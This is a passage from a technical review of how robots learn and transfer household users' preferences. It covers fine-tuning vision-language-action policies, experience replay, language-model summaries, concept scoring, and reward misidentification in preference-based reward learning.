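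Even the best of these scores probably overstates how well the robots followed the user's preferences. π0.5's movement and handling scores are exactly a quarter of its success rates, as is π0-fast's handling score. The simplest explanation is that every successful run scored 1/4, the lowest mark above zero, so none fully met the preference.

Li and colleagues then fine-tuned one version of π0.5 only on demonstrations of preferences, another on a mixture of these and ordinary LIBERO demonstrations, and a third on the ordinary demonstrations first and the preference demonstrations afterwards. The last column shows scores for prompts that worked the preference into their wording or only hinted at it, for example by mentioning that a mug had just come out of the microwave and was too hot to touch.

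| Training | Success with no preference | Movement | Handling | User's tastes | Reworded or hinted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Preferences only | not reported | 85.4 | 76.7 | 85.2 | 42.6 |
| Mixed | 91.0% | 66.1 | 89.3 | 91.3 | 70.1 |
| One after the other | 52.3% | 67.4 | 72.1 | 81.0 | 68.3 |

Hong and colleagues trained a policy on preferences and then on a new task, and it lost the preferences. Li and colleagues used the reverse order, training a policy on ordinary tasks and then on preferences, and it became much worse at tasks without a preference. Both policies lost an ability that the later training did not exercise. Li and colleagues largely prevented the loss by mixing the two kinds of data.

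Mixed training did lower the score for movement preferences, from 85.4 to 66.1. But the policy's success rate fell to 66.9%, so it still followed the preferences almost perfectly in the runs that completed the task. It seems to have had trouble completing the task in an unusual way after also learning the usual one. Li and colleagues trained each version once and repeated only the tests, so some of the difference could be due to chance in training.

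### New layouts and new tasks

When the layout changed, the preferences-only version's score fell from 82 to 28, mostly because it failed the task more often. Its success rate dropped from 85.0% to 37.5%. If its successful runs had followed the preference as well as before, the score would have been about 36, so only about 8 of the 54 points lost came from following the preference less well.

The ratio of the score to the success rate depends on the type of preference. For handling preferences, it was 97% in familiar layouts and 94% in new ones. For preferences based on the user's tastes, it fell from 98% to 61%. How to grip a mug may not depend much on where the mug stands, but to choose the right object or drawer, the robot has to find it among the others.

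Li and colleagues also tested policies on a different task in an unseen layout with the same preference. This test comes closest to measuring whether a preference carries over to a new job in a new home. Task success and preference following both stayed far below their levels in training, even with more data, though they plot the results without giving exact figures.

Policies that learned from five layouts did better than policies that learned from two, even though the total was fixed at about 2,250 demonstrations. Adding demonstrations of the same jobs without a preference also helped, although the number of layouts stayed at three. With these additions, the same scene appeared with two different movements, so the policy had to use the preference to tell which one to make. Garg and colleagues' red and green cubes work in the same way.

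A new task may also conflict with a preference. Li and colleagues gave π0.5 a task and a preference that it could not satisfy while doing the task. It completed the task in 33.3% of trials, followed the preference in 29.2% and did neither in 37.5%. A person would normally ask which mattered more, but the benchmark gives the robot no way to ask.

### Keeping some of the old demonstrations

Engineers might avoid the loss more simply by saving some old demonstrations and mixing them into the new training, a method called *experience replay*. Zhu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?*, trained π0.5 on five single-arm tasks, one after another. Without replay, it finished with an average score of 31.4 out of 100 across the five tasks, and scored 20 and 0 on the first two. With replay, the average was 97.2. Saving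 2% of the demonstrations was enough to keep scores on earlier tasks from falling on average.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) is more optimistic, reporting that pretrained policies resisted forgetting earlier skills in simulated tasks. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the policies kept those skills partly because their original training data included similar tasks. If so, preferences may be more vulnerable than skills, because the instructions in most robot datasets state the goal but not how to reach it.

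None of these replay experiments measured preferences, and Hong and colleagues did not compare self-labelling with replay. To do so, they would fine-tune the policy on unlabelled demonstrations of the new task mixed with some labelled demonstrations from earlier tasks. The policy would still need the command for the old tasks, so it might keep following it in the new one, or it might learn to follow it only with the old objects. If replay worked as well as self-labelling, engineers would not need a recogniser, but they would have to keep the old data.

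### Demonstrations from a single household

Self-labelling works only if the new demonstrations include the styles that the user may request. The recogniser can only label grasps that appear in the recordings, so it cannot supply a low grasp if every recording shows a high one. This is a serious restriction in a home. If a family always holds glasses near the base, a hundred demonstrations would all get the same label, and the policy could reproduce the movement perfectly without using that label. The robot would do what the family usually wants, but it might not respond when a guest asked for something else.

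The recogniser can also only assign labels from a list the engineers wrote in advance. Most of Hong and colleagues' tests offered two options, compared with 290 preferences in Xu and colleagues' benchmark, and the recogniser could not label a recording as neither. If a user grasped a cup by its handle, the system would still label the grasp low or high. LIBERO-PeRM has more variety, but Li and colleagues included only preferences they could put into words and score automatically.

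Neither study required the robot to work out what a user liked from their past behaviour, or to decide whether an old habit applied to a new task. A household robot would have to do both before it had a command to follow.

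## Do abstract descriptions predict what a user wants in unseen tasks?

A robot can describe a user's past behaviour in more general terms to work out what the user likes and whether that applies to a new task. It has to find the right description from a few examples, and the description has to predict what the user wants in tasks the robot has never seen them do.

Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023), in *TidyBot*, found that abstract descriptions work well for predicting where a user wants new objects put. TidyBot is a wheeled robot with an arm that picks things up off the floor and puts them away. In one example, the user puts a yellow shirt and white socks in the drawer, and a dark purple shirt and a black shirt in the closet. A language model summarises this as light-coloured clothes in the drawer and dark-coloured clothes in the closet. Using the summary, it puts black socks and navy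 socks in the closet, and a white shirt and a beige shirt in the drawer. Without the summary, it puts both pairs of socks in the drawer and the beige shirt in the closet, as if the user sorted by type of garment.

Wu and colleagues compared these methods in 96 text scenarios:

| What the model worked from | New objects put in the right place |
| --- | --- |
| Common sense only | 45.6% |
| The user's placements | 78.5% |
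| Its own summary of the placements | 91.2% |
| A person's summary of the placements | 97.5% |

The summary has to name a category. Older language models more often listed the individual objects instead. One of them got 84% of the objects in the examples right but only 76% of the new ones.

In Wu and colleagues' tests on the real robot, TidyBot put away 85% of objects correctly. Once the vision system had assigned an object a category, the language model always chose the right place for that category, so the failures came from finding, recognising and handling objects. The summary also made recognition easier. The vision system was right 95.5% of the time when it chose among the summary's categories, and 70.7% of the time when it chose among the names of all the objects in the scenario.

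The benefit of summarising examples may be smaller with newer models. Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026), in *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, repeated the comparison with four models from 2025, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested their own system, CLIPR, which asks the user questions and writes rules from the answers. These are the average scores on three sets of household choices:

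| Information about the user | Kitchen requests | Tidying | Fetching objects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50.3% | 28.0% | 30.8% |
| Labelled examples | 82.8% | 38.1% | 27.4% |
| Summary of labelled examples | 75.3% | 35.5% | 31.0% |
| Conversation | 64.0% | 33.8% | 60.3% |
| Rules written from a conversation | 83.3% | 47.8% | 67.1% |

Summaries did no better than raw examples overall. Rules did better than raw conversations on all three sets, but some of that advantage may come from extra feedback. Unlike the system that kept the raw conversation, CLIPR could revise its rules when its accuracy dropped.

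### Why new objects are easier than new tasks

In TidyBot's tests, the job and the possible answers stayed the same. The robot chose among two to five places, and the user had already put two objects in each. A rule such as "light-coloured clothes in the drawer" specified the place, so the model only had to decide whether a beige shirt counts as light-coloured.

A new task gives the robot different options to choose from. If the same user asks it to do the washing, a rule about drawers doesn't determine how to divide the clothes into loads. The user may keep light and dark clothes apart so that the colours don't run, in which case the robot should wash them separately. But they may just like the look of a drawer full of pale clothes, and the four placements fit both explanations. The robot needs the right category to handle a new object, but to handle the washing it also has to know why the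 user sorts clothes that way.

### Scoring tasks on concepts

*Robot Behavior Personalization from Sparse User Feedback* (Patel and Chernova, 2024) tested abstract descriptions on a much wider range of tasks. Its system, TAACo, predicts whether a user wants the robot to do a task now, do it later, remind the user to do it, or leave it alone. These preferences concern who does a task and when, not how to do it.

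In interviews, five people aged 65 to 85 each gave their preferences for 74 to 85 household tasks, and often their reasons. Together, the interviews covered 173 different tasks, including watering plants, folding laundry and drilling holes in a wall.

The participants wanted quite different things. Patel and Chernova measured their agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by chance:

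κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The average kappa over all pairs of participants was 0.23, where 0 means that two people agree no more often than chance and 1 means that they always agree. If two people would agree on 40% of tasks by chance, for example, a kappa of 0.23 means that they agree on about 54%. A robot that learned what most people want would often be wrong about a particular user.

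TAACo has GPT-4 score each part of a task (the action, the wider activity, the objects and the places) from 1 to 10 on concepts such as whether an object is fragile or an action is noisy. Each participant had 23 to 27 concepts, some of which came from their own answers. A small neural network takes these scores, along with facts such as whether the user is asleep or has guests, and learns from that person's feedback to predict what they want.

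Suppose a user doesn't want the robot to drill holes because a slip could cause serious damage. The network can learn to leave the user any task with a high damage score. The robot might then avoid sawing a shelf to size, even though sawing involves a different tool and action.

When users explain a choice, TAACo also trains the network to give more weight to the concepts they mention. Without this, the network might notice that the user refused several tasks in the living room and blame the room. These are the results after 40 pieces of feedback, each about one task:

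| Method | Correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| Explicit rules taken from the feedback | about 46% |
| TAACo without concepts | 58.5% |
| GPT-4 with the feedback in its prompt | about 61% |
| TAACo without training on explanations | 64.4% |
| TAACo | 70.9% |
| TAACo with corrected concept scores | 89% |

(Patel and Chernova report TAACo's lead over GPT-4 as 16%. The table treats this as a relative difference, which is how their lead of 54% over the explicit rules works out.)

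The explicit rules did badly because few of them applied to a new task. With only ten pieces of feedback, TAACo did about as well as GPT-4, whose general knowledge makes it good at guessing common preferences. With 40 pieces, TAACo did better than GPT-4, but much stronger language models have appeared since, and that lead might not hold against them.

The concepts may account for only about half of TAACo's 12.4-point gain over the version without them. A version that had concepts but did not train on explanations gained 5.9 points, and training on explanations added the other 6.5. The 5.9-point gain may be the fairer measure of what the concepts add, because a network without concepts cannot learn which concept a user mentioned. With training on explanations, TAACo also gave one of the user's own reasons for 73.6% of its correct predictions, up from 26.4%.

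Most of the robot's mistakes were cautious ones, in which it skipped a task the user wanted done. In 9% of cases, it would have done something the user wanted left alone.

### Where the concepts went wrong

Some errors came from a wrong score. One participant wanted the robot to wait until they were awake to put away pots and pans, because the job is noisy. TAACo did not do the task because GPT-4 had scored pots as involving an open flame. GPT-4 scored each object without information about what the robot would do with it, so the score could not reflect that these pots were going on a shelf.

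Other scores could not be right for everyone. One participant was happy for the robot to mix cake batter because they trusted it to follow a recipe. Another was particular about cooking and wanted to mix the batter themselves. TAACo used a single score for both of them to represent whether people are particular about mixing batter. The network can learn how much this concept matters to each user, but it can't learn that users disagree about whether the concept applies to a task.

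To estimate how much such errors reduced accuracy, Patel and Chernova corrected the scores to match the reasons users gave. Accuracy rose from 71% to 89%. The increase probably overstates what better scoring could achieve. The corrections were based on users' reasons for their choices on the test tasks themselves, so they may have given the network information about which concept mattered in each case. A robot wouldn't have that information in a new task.

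TAACo also cannot represent some details, such as whether the robot operates an object or only works near it. One participant was willing to let the robot pour oil into a pan on the stove but not turn the stove on, because of the fire risk. The stove is in the object list for both tasks. The action descriptions differ, so a concept such as "operates a dangerous appliance" might have separated the tasks, but someone would have had to think of it.

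A combination of conditions can be too rare to learn. One participant didn't mind the robot putting clothes away but didn't want it moving around while they were in the narrow space by the closet. The network had to learn that the robot's movement, the tight space and the user's presence mattered in combination.

Finally, some preferences never came up in training. One participant didn't want the robot to touch their pet, but none of the 40 pieces of feedback covered either of their two pet-grooming tasks. No description of the other tasks would have revealed this preference. The robot would have to ask, or know that many people feel strongly about their pets.

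Such cases were rare, partly because the test tasks were often related to training tasks. The participants' 173 tasks belonged to only 60 activities, and Patel and Chernova held out individual tasks instead of whole activities. A robot tested on pouring oil might already have received feedback on other cooking tasks. Holding out all the cooking tasks would be a harder test, and closer to the problem of applying a habit learned in one kind of task to another.

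### Learning which tasks a user finds hard

*PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes tasks by what they demand of a person. A vision-language model rates each task as low, medium or high on 15 physical and cognitive demands, including strength, reaching overhead, bending down and memory. Because the model rates the whole task in its setting, it should be less prone to errors like the one with the pot and the open flame.

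The robot watches which tasks the user does alone and which they ask it to do, and fits a simple formula to the difference:

preference score = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · x)))

Here x is the list of ratings, with low counted as 0, medium as 1 and high as 2. The weights w measure how strongly each demand predicts a request for help, and b sets the score when every rating is low. If a user asks for help only with high shelves, the weight on reaching overhead becomes large, and any task that involves reaching overhead gets a high score.

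When the user makes a vague request, the model lists several tasks the robot could do and rates how relevant each is. The robot multiplies each task's relevance by its preference score and suggests the two tasks with the highest results. For example, a task with a relevance of 0.9 and a preference score of 0.2 gets 0.18, so it ranks below a task with a relevance of 0.7 and a preference score of 0.9, which gets 0.63.

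Aliasghari and Nejat tested this with the request "help me with the laundry". In three scenarios, the user had previously asked for help with reaching, bending or lifting during other household activities. The washing machine, the room and the request were the same each time, but the robot's most frequent suggestion differed:

| Earlier requests involved | Most frequent suggestion | Trials with a suitable suggestion |
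| --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching high | take the clothing off the top of the dryer | 9 of 10 |
| Bending down | pick the sock up from the floor | 10 of 10 |
| Lifting heavy things | fetch the detergent from the stool | 10 of 10 |

The researchers counted a trial if at least one of the top two suggestions involved the relevant demand and helped start the wash. Without the preference score, neither suggestion involved the relevant demand in 7 reaching trials and 6 lifting trials. The bending scenario is weaker evidence, because the sock stood out and the model may have suggested it for any user.

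Unlike in TidyBot's tests, the robot here had to apply a preference from one set of tasks to a different set. But in each scenario, one demand perfectly separated the tasks the user did from those they delegated, whereas a real person might ask for help because they are tired, busy or bored. The ten trials repeated the same videos, and the researchers judged the suggestions themselves. At the settings used in the table, the robot took about a minute to make its suggestions.

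The 15 demands leave out other reasons for wanting or refusing help. The participant in Patel and Chernova's interviews who was particular about cooking might have found it physically easy, and the formula cannot represent enjoying a task or wanting it done a certain way.

### Written rules in unfamiliar situations

Hyk and Saisubramanian also tested written rules on requests unlike those the system had asked about. Thirty people aged 18 to 30 answered up to five questions about their kitchen preferences. CLIPR turned the answers into rules, while a system called GATE kept the conversation as it was. A language model then chose among possible actions in 14 familiar kinds of situation and 41 unfamiliar ones. Some unfamiliar situations involved new objects, dietary limits or other people. Others had nothing to do with kitchens but still depended on the same preferences, such as whether the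 person preferred healthy or indulgent options.

Writing the preference as a rule made little difference in unfamiliar situations, where transfer mattered most. The rules led to the right choice 87.3% of the time and the raw conversation 85.3%, a difference of less than one situation out of 41. In familiar situations, the figures were 84.0% and 69.5%.

Surprisingly, both methods did better in unfamiliar situations than in familiar ones, probably because common sense was enough to choose correctly in many of the unfamiliar ones. In a separate test with simulated users, models given no information about the user chose correctly in 55.4% of familiar situations and 78.7% of unfamiliar ones. Knowledge of the user could therefore improve results much less in unfamiliar situations, so the high scores there are weak evidence that the rules carried over. A better test would use situations in which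 the user's preference differs from the conventional choice.

### When the learned preference rewards the wrong thing

A robot can predict a user's choices very well and still have learned the wrong preference, because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when a robot acts on such a preference. They trained reward models on comparisons between pairs of recordings, then used the learned rewards to train new policies.

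One simulated robot fed a person with a spoon. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, so a reward for moving the spoon forwards fitted the comparisons about as well as a reward for bringing it close to the mouth. Suppose that the true reward is minus the distance to the mouth in centimetres:

| Position of the spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 cm in front of the mouth | −30 | −30 |
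| 5 cm in front | −5 | −5 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 10 cm behind it | −10 | 10 |

The two rewards encourage the same motion until the spoon reaches the mouth. After that, the learned reward still encourages the robot to keep going, and Tien and colleagues found that their robot, trained on this reward, moved the spoon towards and even behind the person's head.

They saw similar failures in two other tasks, reaching a target and scratching an itch on someone's arm:

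| Task | Unseen comparisons predicted correctly | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The unseen comparisons came from the same kinds of recordings as the training data, so testing on them could not reveal the error. The error appeared when optimizing the policy for the highest score led the robot into situations the recordings did not cover. In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun.

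When the reward model's input left out the food, the feeding robot's success rate fell from 97% to 4%, because the robot brought the spoon near the mouth but spilled the food. With the true reward, a policy whose input also left out the food succeeded 99% of the time.

The scratching task offers some support for abstract concepts. More data, a larger network and perfectly consistent preferences did not produce a working reward, even after the researchers removed irrelevant features. Performance rose sharply when they added a single feature recording whether the robot had scratched the itch. The network already had the measurements needed to work this out but did not learn to combine them. As with TAACo, however, someone had to supply the right concept.

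*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) relates this problem to *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training. In the video game CoinRun, the coin is always on the right, so an agent can learn to run right instead of going for the coin.

### Asking for a reason

One remedy is to ask users why they prefer one recording to another. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, describe a robot that should pick up the larger of two boxes. If the larger box is always red, the robot cannot tell whether the user cares about size or colour. If the user explains, "Because it is larger", the robot can tell that size is the reason.

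Their method represents a recording as a vector φ and the user's reason as a vector ψ. It splits the recording into a part that points in the direction of the reason and a remainder:

φ_reason = ((φ · ψ) / (ψ · ψ)) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_reason

Suppose the first number in each vector stands for size and the second for colour. If φ = (3, 2) and ψ = (1, 0), the two parts are (3, 0) and (0, 2). Training pushes the first part to explain the user's choice. In one version, it also pushes the second part to contribute equally to the scores of the two recordings, so that colour doesn't affect which one scores higher.

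Hwang and colleagues tested this in simulation by swapping the colours after training. In one picking task, a reward model trained on camera images without reasons ranked the right recording higher in only 16.7% of comparisons. Guessing would have scored 50%, so the model had learned to follow the colour. Models trained with reasons scored 70.7% when trained on two tasks and 96.0% when trained on four. In another version of the test, which used object positions instead of images, a quarter of the reasons raised accuracy from 54.0% to 78.3%.

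Reasons helped much less with a new task. The researchers trained a model on pushing an object, pushing it past a wall, and picking it up and placing it beyond a wall. They then tested it on picking and placing without a wall. Accuracy rose from 54.7% without reasons to 66.3% with them, which is not far above guessing. But the same model scored only 65.0% on the most similar training task, so the main difficulty may have been learning what makes a good pick-and-place attempt rather than transferring it. The reasons also all came from the simulator, and real users may give vaguer ones.

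Similarly, *Masked IRL* (2025) uses the user's command to infer which parts of the scene matter, so that the reward model can filter out the rest.

### How general the description should be

The robot can also try to infer the reason for a user's behaviour itself. In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) describe a robot that sees someone pack a paintbrush for an art class. A reward function learned from this demonstration may favour packing paintbrushes but give arbitrary scores to modelling clay. GIFT uses a language model to compare what the user did with behaviour the user did not prefer, and to write down the likely intent, such as "pack art supplies". When the robot encounters the clay, the language model matches it to the paintbrush because it plays the same role, so the robot gives it the same reward.

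Matching objects by appearance or name led to mistakes. A scrubbing brush looks like a paintbrush, and the word "toothbrush" resembles "paintbrush". Across four tasks with more than 50 unseen objects, GIFT was better than the next best method at predicting which of two recordings the user would prefer, by 20% in the two more complex tasks and 7% in the other two. Like TidyBot's tests, these changed the objects and layouts but not the job.

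Amin and colleagues point out that the language model may describe the intent too broadly or too narrowly. The paintbrush fits both "pack art supplies" and "pack painting supplies", but only the first includes modelling clay. Similarly, a robot that saw its user wash an apple could infer "wash apples", "wash fruit" or "wash food". If it inferred "wash food", it would also wash bread. GIFT does not measure its confidence or abstain when its confidence is low.

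A user could clarify a correction by changing the scene. If someone steers a robot carrying coffee away from a laptop, the robot might learn either to avoid laptops or to keep liquids away from electronics. Replacing the coffee with a book and letting the robot pass over the laptop would rule out the first interpretation. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (2026) presents a system that learns from changes to the scene as well as corrections to the robot's movement. An earlier method that used only movement corrections could not learn some of the features. The versions that learned from the geometry of the scene were better at capturing preferences that depend on an object's properties, but they tended to apply what they learned too widely.
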